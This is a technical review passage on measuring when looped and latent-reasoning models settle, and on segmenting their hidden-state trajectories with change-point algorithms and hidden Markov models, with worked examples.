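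It is unclear whether training a detector helps. On 8,517 test questions, Pagadala compared Ouro-1.4B's gate with a classifier trained to predict whether the answer would change again. Which one saved more loops depended on how the thresholds were chosen. The classifier saved 5.3 percentage points more of the loops under a rule that allowed for sampling error in the accuracy loss, but the gate saved 2.2 points more under a rule that used only the measured loss. The classifier had no demonstrated advantage over the untrained KL test, and it lowered accuracy by 3.26 points on an unfamiliar benchmark.

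Stopping rules for continuous thoughts can have little to do with convergence. In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fed the hidden states of ordinary reasoning models back as inputs. They ended the latent phase when the entropy of the decoded distribution rose above 7 or its top token was an end marker. Entropy tended to rise during the latent phase, so this rule responds to growing uncertainty, whereas a KL test checks that the distribution has stopped changing much. Because the scale of the entropy differed more than tenfold between problems, no single threshold worked well, and they then trained a model to decide when to stop.

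### What happens when a Sudoku solver finishes

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, recorded how a state behaves around a known moment of completion. They ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus from a list compiled by members of a players' forum. One version combines information across the grid with attention, and the other uses an MLP, a simpler learned mixing layer. Both normally run for 16 outer steps. Each outer step contains three slow updates, and six fast updates precede each slow one. The researchers ran both models for 512 outer steps without changing the weights.

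| | Attention model | MLP model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved by step 16 | 59.2% | 74.4% |
| Solved by step 512 | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Median solving step after step 16 | 62 | 43 |
| Not solved by step 512 | 12.5% | 8.1% |

More than two thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were unfinished computations. The puzzles that the attention model never solved had a slightly lower median difficulty rating than the others. The dataset rates difficulty by how often a conventional solver has to backtrack.

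Krishna and colleagues then measured the relative change of the slow and fast states at every step and aligned the trajectories at the first step where the decoded grid was entirely correct. On puzzles that the attention model solved after step 16, the slow state's median change rose from 0.238 just before the solving step to 0.878 at that step, then fell to less than a tenth of that peak. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the change at the solving step was the slow state's largest up to that point. The fast state's largest change came at the solving step in only 35% of them.

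In the MLP model, the fast state moved about as much in the eight steps before the solution as in the eight before those, so it did not settle gradually. A change in the decoded grid does not explain the slow state's jump, because many earlier steps also changed the grid but moved the slow state much less.

A segmentation method should find events like this, where a large reorganisation is followed by little further change. However, the researchers located the jump by checking every grid against the correct solution, and it would be harder to use as a detector when nobody knows the answer. A detector would also have to avoid false alarms on the puzzles that remain unsolved, whose states keep moving strongly too. With only one measurement per outer step, the jump could belong to any of three slow updates.

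For the attention model on this task, low motion in the fast state is good evidence that the model has solved the puzzle. At step 16, the fast state had a median change of 0.025 on puzzles already solved and 0.763 on those the model would solve later. Of the 875 puzzles it solved, 859 stayed solved at every later step, and the other 16 were correct again by step 512. High motion doesn't indicate whether the model will eventually solve a puzzle.

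Whether a state counts as complete depends on how the researcher reads it. In Sudoku, the standard readout takes the highest-scoring digit in each cell, which gave 531 correct grids at step 16 for another attention checkpoint. A search program that applied the rules of Sudoku to the model's top four digits in each cell found 754. The program did part of the solving, so these states were not necessarily complete. On mazes, an exact comparison with the reference path undercounts complete states because it treats valid alternative routes as failures.

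### Orbits, drifts and slow oscillations

Some states never settle. Huginn's developers plotted tokens whose states orbit, such as the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, and others whose states drift in one direction, such as the word "wrong" in an unsafe question. They suggested that the model could use drift to count its loops, but didn't test this. Tokens whose states don't settle appear to be rare, based on counts by Blayney and colleagues.

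An orbit of constant size never passes the relative-change or second-order test unless it is very small, but it passes the KL test if the motion doesn't affect the output. Detecting a repeating cycle requires comparing the state with one from two or more loops earlier. For a state that alternates between 5 and 7, the relative change never falls below 28%, but the difference from two loops before is zero. Drift is harder to classify because a slow enough drift passes all three tests.

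Oscillations that die out slowly are a more common source of delay. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, analysed what happens near a fixed point, where the update is approximately linear. They split the state's displacement from the fixed point into an oscillating part u and the remainder e:

- u_{t+1} = S u_t
- e_{t+1} = A e_t + B u_t

S shrinks the oscillation by a factor r in each loop while flipping or rotating it. A may shrink the remainder much faster, but B keeps feeding the oscillation into it, so the remainder ends up settling at the slower rate. The number of loops needed to get within a small distance δ of the fixed point is, up to a constant,

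log(1/δ) / (−log r)

For δ = 0.01, r = 0.5 gives about 7 loops and r = 0.9 gives about 44. A single slow oscillation with r = 0.9 can therefore make a computation take about 44 loops to settle, even if every other part halves its distance in each loop. If the oscillation has r = 1, the computation never settles.

Park and Rusch tested this in HRM, where the oscillation is a spiral, and in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a looped puzzle solver whose state flips back and forth. In states already close to a solution, they halved or removed the oscillating part once, then let the model continue normally. The rest of the state responded as the linear formula predicted. In FPRM, removing the oscillation made the state settle sooner, by about the predicted number of loops, without changing the decoded answer, which suggests that the oscillation only delays settling near a solution.

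Oscillation in the hidden state can be useful before the output has stabilised. Suppressing FPRM's back-and-forth motion at that stage reduced performance. A researcher can reasonably treat a long period of oscillation after the answer has stabilised as the end of a segment, but filtering out every oscillation before segmenting could remove some of the computation. Park and Rusch instead built a new architecture in which certain rotations of the state do not affect the rest of the computation, so a convergence test can safely ignore them.

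### Wrong answers at rest and right answers in motion

In the Sudoku study, the hidden state mostly kept moving on puzzles without a solution. On other puzzles, recursive solvers settle on wrong answers. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that some of TRM's failures persisted despite longer runs and random perturbations to the state. TRM solved 91.6% of a set of hard mazes in a standard run, and the same percentage when given up to 6,400 steps and a checker to pick out any valid path that appeared during the run. Adding random perturbations raised this only to 92.4%.

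TRM's halting score was a poor guide to which states were correct. When Shi and colleagues removed the checker and returned the answer with the highest halting score from the long run, accuracy on the mazes fell to 85.1%, although the model had passed through more correct answers than it selected. Changing the input and restarting did help, for instance after adding a tentative guess about whether a cell belongs to the path. Since the input is part of the update rule, changing it can remove a wrong fixed point. With this method, TRM reached 99.1% on the mazes without a checker.

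These results are compatible with the Sudoku study. The two studies used different puzzles, and a state can keep moving while trapped around a wrong answer, because an attractor can be a cycle. In either case, a settled state's answer needs a separate check.

In language models, the answer is often ready long before the state settles. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo (another retrofitted looped model), the top choice after the first loop was already the final one for 76% to 89% of generated tokens. Between 73% and 88% of the change in the output distribution came after the top choice was final. Huginn was more gradual. Its top choice was final for 33% of tokens at the first loop, and for 90% only by loops 8 to 11 of the 16 they ran. Its top choice changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token on average, even though almost all of its states settled.

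These figures probably understate how much the later loops contribute to reasoning. Many tokens in a written solution are easy to predict from the preceding text, and a final choice can still be wrong. Harder mathematics problems did not lead to noticeably more changes of choice, which is what one would expect if the model handled most of the difficulty in the written text.

Later loops can make predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each loop predicts the next token of the prompt, where the right token is known. The reasoning-tuned versions of Ouro mostly did best at the first or second loop. By the last loop, their loss was 5% higher than at the first in the smaller model and 22% higher in the larger one. A researcher trying to detect when a computation in these models is complete would have to check every loop and couldn't assume that the last state is the best.

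### Which looped models contract

An update contracts if it brings nearby states closer together, as "halve s and add 3" does. An update that contracts everywhere leads every starting state to the same fixed point. Settling is a weaker property, because a state can stop changing even if the update would magnify some disturbances, as long as those disturbances don't occur.

In TRM, for example, the states settled even though neither the attention model's update nor the MLP model's contracts in every direction. Krishna and colleagues measured how a single further step at step 512 changes a small displacement of the state. On solved puzzles, the attention model shrank displacements along the trajectory's own direction to 0.25–0.31 of their size but magnified those in the worst direction about 27-fold. When the researchers pushed a completed state in the worst direction, the displacement usually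 grew at first, then shrank to about a tenth of its original size within 16 steps. In the MLP model, it was still about 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps, with a wide margin of error.

Many apparent disagreements about language models come from comparing different tests. Olszowiec and colleagues count a token as settled if the late moves of its hidden state are less than a quarter as long as the early ones. Dau and colleagues add random noise to the state and track whether the noise grows or shrinks. Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026) use an indirect test in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*. It is based on the cache, the stored values through which later tokens attend to earlier ones. A looped model normally stores one set of these values per loop. If the states have reached fixed points, the set from the final loop should be able to replace the others.

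| Model | Tokens that settle (Olszowiec and colleagues) | Benchmark score with all caches → final cache only (Prairie and colleagues) | Size of noise after each loop (Dau and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | 98–100% | 41.0 → 40.5 | × 0.892 |
| Parcae (1.3B) | 98–100% | 28.8 → 21.4 | not measured |
| Ouro (2.6B) | 93–96% | 59.8 → 26.6 | not measured |
| Ouro (1.4B) | 10–19% | 54.6 → 25.2 | not measured |

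Huginn passes all three tests, but the noise test does not rule out expansion in a few directions. Random noise in a state of 5,280 numbers has only a tiny component along any one direction, so the test could easily miss such expansion. Ouro-1.4B fails both tests applied to it, which is consistent with its drift over 128 loops.

The larger Parcae models settle but fail the cache test, and Prairie and colleagues traced the reason. With a shared cache, the states of the 770-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions still settle, but at fixed points that differ from the original ones by up to 177.5% of the state's length. In the smaller versions, the difference is at most 1.69%. Keeping the original cache for just the first layer of the first loop restored the larger models' performance. A model that fails the cache test may therefore still settle. Whether Ouro-2.6B settles remains unclear,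 because the quarter-length criterion is lenient over only six loops and the model's poor cache result has more than one possible explanation.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a model settle. Prairie and colleagues trained Parcae-style models of four sizes from scratch and found that the states settled when the number of loops varied during training, but not when it was fixed. Dau and colleagues took Sona, a 543-million-parameter model already trained with a fixed number of loops, and trained it for 1,000 more steps with a varying number. Noise still grew by a factor of 1.053 per loop, compared with 1.069 after the same amount of extra training with a fixed number. They concluded that varying the number of loops doesn't cause contraction.

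The Parcae experiment is the better guide to what training from scratch does. A thousand extra steps may be too few to reshape a model that had already trained for 40,000. Sona is also an unusual test case. It runs one block four times and then a different block four times, so it has no single update whose fixed point it could approach. Training with a fixed number of loops can also produce a model that settles. Huang and colleagues trained a model with five loops but computed the training signal through only the last two. Running the trained model for 64 loops raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 2%. When they computed the signal through all five loops, the increase was more than 25%.

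To segment a recorded trajectory, a researcher needs to know whether it settles, and can test this without knowing how the model came to behave that way. Running the model several times longer than usual, as Blayney and colleagues did, tests this directly for models such as Huginn, which was trained with many different numbers of loops. The test is less informative for Ouro, which was trained with only four loops.

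## Locating abrupt changes along the trajectory

A trajectory can change course well before it settles, for instance when a model finishes one intermediate result and starts on the next. A researcher can find such points by plotting a few simple measures of movement or running a change-point algorithm, which divides a series where its statistical properties change. Both methods find real jumps easily, but they can also produce false boundaries when the computation is smooth.

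### Size, direction and size ratio

The displacement Δ_t = z_{t+1} − z_t is the move from one recorded state to the next. It gives three signals:

- size: ‖Δ_t‖
- direction: cos(Δ_t, Δ_{t−1})
- size ratio: λ_t = log(‖Δ_t‖ / ‖Δ_{t−1}‖)

The size ratio is positive when the moves are growing and negative when they are shrinking. If each step halves the state s and adds 3, a state starting at 22 makes moves of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the ratio is log 0.5 = −0.69 every time. Steady convergence gives a flat line, so any departure from it is easy to see.

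Duraipandian and colleagues computed these signals for a Coconut model and the CODI model described earlier, using 8,792 word problems from the GSM8K collection. Both models are based on GPT-2 small and have six latent positions. CODI's size ratio stayed slightly negative throughout. Coconut made a short move from the second position to the third, where its size ratio spiked. The researchers interpret the short move as possible premature convergence and the spike as the model branching into several candidate lines of reasoning.

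Both observations probably come from the same short move. The log ratio at the third position compares the length of the move out of it with the length of the move into it. If the five moves had lengths 10, 4, 10, 10 and 10, the log ratios would be −0.92, 0.92, 0 and 0. The positive spike would mean only that the moves had returned to their usual length, so it is weak evidence of branching.

Six positions yield only five displacements, four cosines and four size ratios, so one unusual displacement can affect half the cosines and half the ratios. Averaging over thousands of problems makes each value more precise but does not lengthen the trajectory. The average profiles were similar across seven categories of problem, so the researchers attributed them mainly to the architecture. A boundary between reasoning steps should depend on the problem, so an average over problems could miss it.

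Coconut's spike, the sharpest change in its trajectory, disappeared under SIM-CoT, a training method that adds a decoder to align each latent position with its written step. This may be because every position now holds a new step, so every move crosses a step boundary and none stands out. Counting spikes would then find fewer steps in the SIM-CoT model than in Coconut, even though the SIM-CoT model separates them better.

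### Lingering and leaping in HRM

Recursive puzzle solvers produce longer trajectories with clearer jumps. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, measured HRM's error on hard Sudokus after each pass through its outer loop. The average error over all test puzzles fell smoothly. But on individual puzzles that the model solved, the error dropped quickly to a fairly low level, stayed there for many passes, and then suddenly fell to zero.

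Averaging across puzzles hides leaps that occur at different passes, just as averaging across tokens hides changes that occur at different loops. A researcher therefore has to locate the leaps in each puzzle separately.

Ren and Liu describe four kinds of trajectory:

- The model solves the puzzle within the first few passes.
- The state lingers around one point, then leaps and reaches the solution almost immediately.
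- The state wanders or oscillates without reaching a solution.
- The state settles at a fixed point whose answer is wrong.

For one puzzle on which HRM lingered, Ren and Liu found a wrong fixed point and a correct one, and restarted the model from many states around them. From states closer to the correct point, it reached the solution in one or two passes. From states closer to the wrong point, it stayed trapped for a long and variable time, sometimes permanently. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses an answer and gets stuck on it, and that most of the passes before a leap make no real progress. Segmenting such a run would give a stuck segment and a solved one, quite unlike a series of written steps.

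The timing of the leap is better evidence than its direction. Ren and Liu describe the leap as orthogonal to the earlier movement, but they rely on two-dimensional PCA plots. PCA tends to align its first axis with a large leap, so the second axis shows the smaller movements around it. The timing agrees with the large jump that Krishna and colleagues found at TRM's solving step.

A change in the state can also lead away from the answer. On very easy Sudokus, with only one row or one cell blank, HRM often reached the correct grid and then moved to a wrong one. It stayed stable on only about 75% of such puzzles. Ren and Liu fixed this by adding partly solved puzzles to the training data.

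### The cost of a segment and the penalty for a boundary

Change-point algorithms make the search for jumps systematic. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the common approach of choosing the segmentation that minimises

total = sum of the segment costs + β × number of boundaries

The cost measures how badly a simple model fits a segment. A common choice is the squared error, the sum of squared differences between the values and their segment's mean. Adding a boundary never raises this cost, so without the penalty β the best segmentation would put every distinct value in its own segment.

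Take the series 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0, 2.1, 2, 1.9, 2, which jumps in the middle. As one segment it has a mean of 1 and a cost of 8.04. Split in the middle, it has means of 0 and 2 and a total cost of 0.04. A straight ramp, 0, 0.3, 0.6, …, 2.1, also gets cheaper when split, although it has no boundary:

| Series | Cost as one segment | Cost when split in the middle | Cost when split, plus a penalty of 1 |
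| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step | 8.04 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Ramp | 3.78 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

With a penalty of 1, the algorithm places one boundary in each series. A penalty of 5 would remove the boundary in the ramp and keep the one in the step, but this does not work in general. Doubling the ramp's slope would quadruple all its costs, and splitting it would then save 11.52, more than splitting the step saves.

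Smooth convergence, which is common in looped models, also creates false boundaries. Under the rule "halve s and add 3", the states after eight successive loops are 14, 10, 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25, 6.13 and 6.06. With a penalty of 1, the best segmentation has boundaries after the first, second and third loops, even though the same rule produced every value.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) subtracts a straight-line trend before looking for change-points. Doing so here would flatten the ramp completely, but it would also remove most of a real step. After detrending, splitting the step series in the middle saves only 0.53 instead of 8.00, so the boundary goes undetected with a penalty of 1.

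Fitting a separate line to each segment works better. The ramp then has no fitting error as a single segment, while the step has an error of 2.25 as a single segment and 0.02 when split. Curved trajectories would still be a problem.

Plotting the size of each displacement is a quick additional check. In the step series, six displacements have size 0.1 and one has size 2.1, while all seven in the ramp have size 0.3.

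### Searching every segmentation with PELT

A series of n points has 2^(n−1) possible segmentations, which is 128 for eight points and about 2.1 billion for Huginn's 32 loops. Dynamic programming finds the best one without trying them all. Let F(s) be the lowest total for the first s points, and C the cost of a segment. If the last boundary comes after point t, then

F(s) = min over t < s of [F(t) + C(y_{t+1}, …, y_s) + β]

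The recursion starts from F(0) = −β because the first segment has no boundary before it. In the step series with β = 1, the first four points give F(4) = 0.02. Putting the last boundary after the fourth point gives F(8) = 0.02 + 0.02 + 1 = 1.04, compared with 8.04 for no boundary. For 32 points, the search requires only 528 segment costs.

Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT (pruned exact linear time), also discards candidates that can no longer win. With squared error, it drops t as soon as

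F(t) + C(y_{t+1}, …, y_s) ≥ F(s)

From then on, a last boundary at s will always do at least as well as one at t. The expected running time grows only in proportion to the length of the series under certain conditions, mainly that the number of boundaries grows with the length. In the worst case, it still grows with the square of the length. Pruning hardly matters for 32 loops, but it helps with a series over thousands of tokens.

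An older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single boundary, then searches each side separately. It is usually faster but can miss the best overall solution. On several years of North Atlantic wave heights, it found six boundaries while PELT found 17, and it missed every change between calm and stormy periods from 2008 to 2012.

PELT is exact, meaning that it finds the segmentation with the lowest total of cost and penalty. It cannot correct a poorly chosen cost function or penalty, and it finds the false boundary in the ramp as reliably as the real one in the step.

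### Detecting a change while the model runs

PELT works on a finished recording. A monitor that has to react while a model is still computing can use CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The method needs one probability distribution p₀ for values before the change and another, p₁, for values after it. It adds up the evidence for the second:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log [p₁(y_t) / p₀(y_t)])

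The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative sums to zero keeps a long period without change from cancelling later evidence of a change.

Suppose the values vary around 0 before the change and around 2 after it, with a standard deviation of 1. Each value y contributes 2(y − 1) to the sum. In the step series, the sum stays at zero for four points, then rises to 2.2 and 4.2. With h = 4, the alarm comes at the second point after the jump. The ramp series also sets off an alarm when the sum reaches 5.2 at the last point.

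*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to find where written reasoning shifts from uncertainty to confidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses it to detect where a language model starts making things up. With thresholds set to allow one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum average delay is about 1.3 tokens. Itkin's fastest detector caught only 24% of cases and took 11.5 tokens to detect those. That delay would be longer than the entire latent phase of a model with six latent positions.

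Bayesian online detection gives probabilities instead of a single alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length r_t, the number of observations since the last change. At each new value, every possible run either grows by one or ends:

- growth: P(r_t = r + 1, data so far) = P(r_{t−1} = r, earlier data) × π_r × (1 − H)
- reset: P(r_t = 0, data so far) = sum over r of P(r_{t−1} = r, earlier data) × π_r × H

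Here π_r is the probability density of the new value, predicted from the r values in the current run. H is the hazard, the prior probability of a change at each point. If a change is equally likely at every point and segments last L points on average, H is 1/L. Dividing the results by their sum turns them into probabilities.

Suppose that after four values near 0, a run of length 4 has a probability of 75% and a new run of length 0 has a probability of 25%, with H = 1/4. The next value is 2.1, which has a density of 0.01 under the old run and 0.2 under a new run. The updated probabilities are about 10% for length 5, 65% for length 1 and 25% for length 0. The most likely run length drops from 4 to 1, which places the change just before the new value.

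The probability of run length 0 was 25% both before and after the jump. With a constant hazard H, this probability equals H whatever the data, so plotting it as the "probability of a boundary" would show a flat line. A drop in the most likely run length indicates a boundary instead.

Adams and MacKay's version treats the values within a segment as independent draws from one distribution. This describes hidden states poorly, because a network computes them from one another. The assumed segment length also matters much more over six latent positions than in their examples, one of which used an expected segment length of 250 for a series of 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well.

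### The closest use on reasoning models

No published study appears to have used PELT, CUSUM or Bayesian online detection to segment the trajectory of a latent-reasoning model. The closest application is to written reasoning, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), where Du, Hoyle and colleagues looked for the steps that decide a model's answer. They split a Qwen3 model's solutions at every blank line, generated 50 continuations from each split, and recorded the share that reached the original final answer. In one geometry problem, a step rechecking a point's coordinates raised this share from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier, similarly worded check had no effect.

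Du and colleagues used PELT, with a loss function suited to count data, to find where the share changed level. They then kept a boundary only if the change was very likely larger than 10 percentage points and could be placed at one step from the data. This left 7,563 of 17,310 boundaries. When they selected steps using half of the continuations and checked them on the other half, 97% to 99% were confirmed. A conventional test applied to each step separately flagged many more steps, but only 10% to 36% of those were confirmed.

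The method was much less reliable on gradual changes. It named a single decisive step in 81% of simulated series that rose steadily over five steps, and in 67% of those that rose over ten. Checking on held-out continuations cannot catch this error, because the ramp appears in both halves. Du and colleagues estimated that only 2% to 13% of their real series were ramp-like, depending on the model and the measure. The proportion could be much higher in looped models, whose states often settle gradually.

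Their approach could still apply to latent reasoning. A researcher could decode the state after each loop, record the probability of the correct answer, and segment that series. The segments would show when the answer becomes readable, but they could miss intermediate results that don't affect the answer's probability until later.

### Setting the penalty and estimating false alarms

A common starting point is the Bayesian information criterion, which charges log n for each parameter that a boundary adds. With squared-error cost and noise of variance σ², counting the new segment's mean and the boundary's position as two parameters gives

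β = 2σ² log n

*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) uses this penalty and estimates σ from the spread of the differences between neighbouring values, so that a few large jumps do not inflate it. This estimate fails on smooth series. In the ramp, every difference is 0.3, so the estimated noise and the penalty are both zero, and the algorithm puts each of the eight points in its own segment.

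The failure matters here because a hidden-state trajectory contains almost no measurement noise. With the same weights, input and starting state, a model produces the same trajectory apart from small numerical differences, so the variation that the formula treats as noise is part of the computation.

Simulation is a better way to set the penalty. Du and colleagues generated 1,000 flat series for each model and dataset, with realistic lengths and sampling noise. They chose the smallest penalty on their list that produced a boundary in at most 2% of these series. Longer series can need higher penalties because they offer more chances for a false boundary. The penalty was 5 for solutions of 11 to 15 steps and 8 for solutions of about 300 steps.

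For a looped model, testing the algorithm on flat simulated series would underestimate its false-alarm rate, so the simulated series should settle as smoothly as the real ones. A researcher could fit one contracting linear rule to a recorded trajectory, simulate new trajectories from that rule with disturbances as large as the rule's errors, and count how often the algorithm reports a boundary. This is not a full test of gradual against abrupt change, but it would reveal a penalty so low that the algorithm splits every converging series.

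Even at a low rate, false alarms add up over a long answer. If a method places a false boundary in 2% of the series that have no boundaries, it will do so for about two tokens in a 100-token answer analysed token by token. A CUSUM monitor tuned to one false alarm per 100 observations would raise about 32 over the 3,200 states that Huginn produces for the same answer.

It also helps to vary the penalty. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change* treats the boundaries that remain at the highest penalty as the strongest candidates. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a range of penalties. The algorithm finds exactly one boundary in the step series at any penalty between 0.02 and 8, but it finds exactly one in the ramp only between about 0.5 and 2.9. At a penalty of 0.2, it splits the ramp into four equal pieces.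 A boundary count that keeps changing with the penalty suggests that the algorithm is approximating a smooth curve with flat segments.

### Many correlated dimensions

The squared-error cost for a series of vectors adds up the errors in every dimension, so dimensions with large values can dominate it. *When to Switch* (2026) rescales each dimension to the same spread before using PELT to divide recordings of robot movements into skills. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and rescaling them this way can amplify many that barely change.

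Rescaling also doesn't remove correlations between dimensions, which affect the false-alarm rate. Suppose a 32-loop Huginn trajectory contained only random noise of equal size in each of its 5,280 dimensions, and the penalty for a split were log 32 for each dimension's new mean. If the dimensions were independent, their fluctuations would average out, making a false boundary extremely unlikely. If they all moved together, a split at any given loop would improve the fit by more than the penalty about 6% of the time, and there are 31 possible splits. Real hidden states fall somewhere between these extremes, so setting the penalty requires simulations with realistic correlations.

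One remedy is to estimate and remove the correlations, but 32 states are far too few to estimate the relationships among 5,280 dimensions, so a researcher would have to pool many questions and keep a limited number of components. Itkin's results also suggest using a few well-chosen dimensions. On a 64-dimensional network state, a statistic sensitive to a shift in any direction took 18.1 tokens to detect a change, compared with 12.7 for a single direction chosen from labelled examples.

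Kernel change-point detection avoids choosing dimensions by working with a similarity score k between pairs of states. The cost of a segment with n states is

Σ_i k(y_i, y_i) − (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j k(y_i, y_j)

Kernel change-point detection measures how much the states within a segment differ from one another. *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings* (2026) applies the method to vectors that represent sentences, which makes it a natural candidate for hidden states. The choice of similarity score matters. Cosine similarity, for example, would ignore changes in a state's magnitude.

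Correlation over time is a separate problem. *Nonparametric Multi Change Point Detection for Markov Chains via Adaptive Clustering* (2026) tested a version of PELT on a simulated series in which each value depended on the one before, and PELT reported eight boundaries where there were three. *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* (2025) extends the theory of kernel methods to observations that depend on nearby ones, but assumes that observations more than m places apart are independent. The states of a looped model don't meet this condition, because each one is computed from the one before it.

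A more suitable cost measures how well one rule predicts each state from the previous one. Killick and colleagues tested PELT with a cost of this kind, which fits a separate autoregressive model to each segment. With this cost, the series 14, 10, 8, 7, … forms a single segment, because "halve s and add 3" predicts every value exactly. A boundary would mean that the best-fitting rule had changed. Since the network's weights stay the same from loop to loop, the state would have reached a region where the same weights move it differently. PELT fits each segment separately, so it cannot detect when an earlier rule returns. Detecting that requires a model with recurring discrete states.

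## Fitting hidden-state models from neuroscience

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes a series as switching among a few discrete conditions that can recur and that nobody observes directly. Neuroscientists have used HMMs since the 1990s to divide recordings of brain activity, which, like hidden-state reasoning, have no punctuation to mark the divisions. They call the conditions hidden states, but this report calls them "regimes" because it already uses "hidden state" for a vector inside a network.

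### Why averaging hides switches

Neurons fire erratically, so neuroscientists often repeat an experiment many times and average the recordings. Averaging hides abrupt switches that happen at a different moment in each trial, as it does with HRM's leaps. Suppose activity jumps from 0 to 2 once in each of four trials, at the third, fourth, fifth and sixth measurement respectively. The average is 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2, which rises gradually even though activity jumped abruptly in every trial.

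The taste cortex seems to behave this way. According to *Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior*, its neurons switch together to a pattern related to how pleasant a taste is, at any time from about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the taste arrives, so averaging across trials makes the sudden switch look gradual. An HMM estimates the time of the switch in each trial separately. Disturbing the taste cortex for half a second affected the animals' facial reactions only if it came before the switch.

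Abeles, Bergman and colleagues fitted an HMM to simultaneous recordings of several neurons in monkeys (*Cortical activity flips among quasi-stationary states*, 1995). They could reliably tell apart six to eight regimes, and several neurons changed their firing rates together at the transitions. Seidemann and colleagues found similar sequences of regimes in the frontal cortex during a memory task (*Simultaneously recorded single units in the frontal cortex go through sequences*, 1996). Jones, Fontanini and colleagues found that each taste stimulus reliably produced its own sequence of regimes, although the switching times varied from trial to trial (*Natural stimuli evoke dynamic sequences of states in sensory cortical ensembles*, 2007).

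Two later brain-imaging studies are closer to the problem of dividing reasoning. *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory* (Baldassano et al., 2017) used an HMM that can only move forward through a sequence of activity patterns, one for each event in a story. The fitted events were short in sensory regions and long in higher-order regions, so the boundaries within the same experience differed between brain regions.

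Anderson, Pyke and Fincham (2016), in *Hidden Stages of Cognition Revealed in Patterns of Brain Activation*, divided mathematical problem solving into encoding, planning, solving and responding. They checked these labels by changing the task. Planning took longer when the solution method was less obvious, and solving took longer when the problem needed more calculations. A similar check would suit latent reasoning because a researcher can easily add a calculation to a problem and see which segment gets longer.

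### The parts of an HMM

An HMM has three sets of probabilities:

- initial: π_i, the probability of starting in regime i
- transition: T_ij, the probability of moving from regime i to regime j
- emission: e_i(y), the probability (or probability density) of observing y in regime i

The probability of a path of regimes s₁, s₂, …, s_n together with the data is

π_{s₁} e_{s₁}(y₁) × T_{s₁s₂} e_{s₂}(y₂) × … × T_{s_{n−1}s_n} e_{s_n}(y_n)

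In a hidden Markov model, the next regime depends only on the current one, and each observation depends only on the regime at that moment. Spike counts usually follow a Poisson distribution in these models, with a separate firing rate for each neuron. A normal distribution suits the vectors in a language model more naturally.

### Fitting by expectation-maximization

If the researcher knew the regime at each point, estimating the probabilities would only require counting and averaging. If the probabilities were known, it would be possible to infer the regimes. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two. The expectation step runs through the series in both directions:

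- forward: α_t(j) = e_j(y_t) × Σ_i α_{t−1}(i) T_ij, starting from α₁(j) = π_j e_j(y₁)
- backward: β_t(i) = Σ_j T_ij e_j(y_{t+1}) β_{t+1}(j), starting from β_n(i) = 1

Combining them gives the probability of each regime, and of each pair of neighbouring regimes, given the whole series:

- γ_t(i) = α_t(i) β_t(i) / Σ_k α_t(k) β_t(k)
- ξ_t(i, j) = α_t(i) T_ij e_j(y_{t+1}) β_{t+1}(j) / Σ_k α_n(k)

The maximization step then counts and averages with these probabilities as weights:

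- π_i = γ₁(i)
- T_ij = Σ_t ξ_t(i, j) / Σ_t γ_t(i), summing over every point except the last
- mean of regime i = Σ_t γ_t(i) y_t / Σ_t γ_t(i)

A full round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the data, but EM can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Researchers therefore run it from many random starting guesses and compare the results.

### Decoding the regimes

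Once the model is fitted, there are two common ways to assign regimes. Posterior decoding takes the most probable regime at each point, using γ. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path as a whole by replacing the sum in the forward pass with a maximum:

v_t(j) = e_j(y_t) × max_i [v_{t−1}(i) T_ij]

It records which i won each time and traces the path back from the end.

The two can give different impressions of a gradual change. Take the step series from the previous section (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0, 2.1, 2, 1.9, 2) and the ramp (0, 0.3, 0.6, …, 2.1). Let the two regimes have means of 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 1, equal initial probabilities and a 0.95 probability of staying put. The Viterbi path switches once in each series, after the fourth point. The posterior probability of the second regime looks different:

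| Series | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Point 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step | 2% | 12% | 90% | 98% |
| Ramp | 19% | 42% | 70% | 89% |

Neuroscientists often leave a point unassigned unless one regime has a posterior probability above 0.8. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* (Benozzo, Ferrucci and colleagues, 2026) also required that probability to stay above 0.8 for at least 50 milliseconds. The 0.8 threshold alone would leave the ramp's fourth and fifth points unassigned but would assign every point of the step. The unassigned points only hint at gradual change, because a ramp's transition would also look sharp if the noise were much smaller than the distance between the regimes.

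### Persistence and the cost of a brief switch

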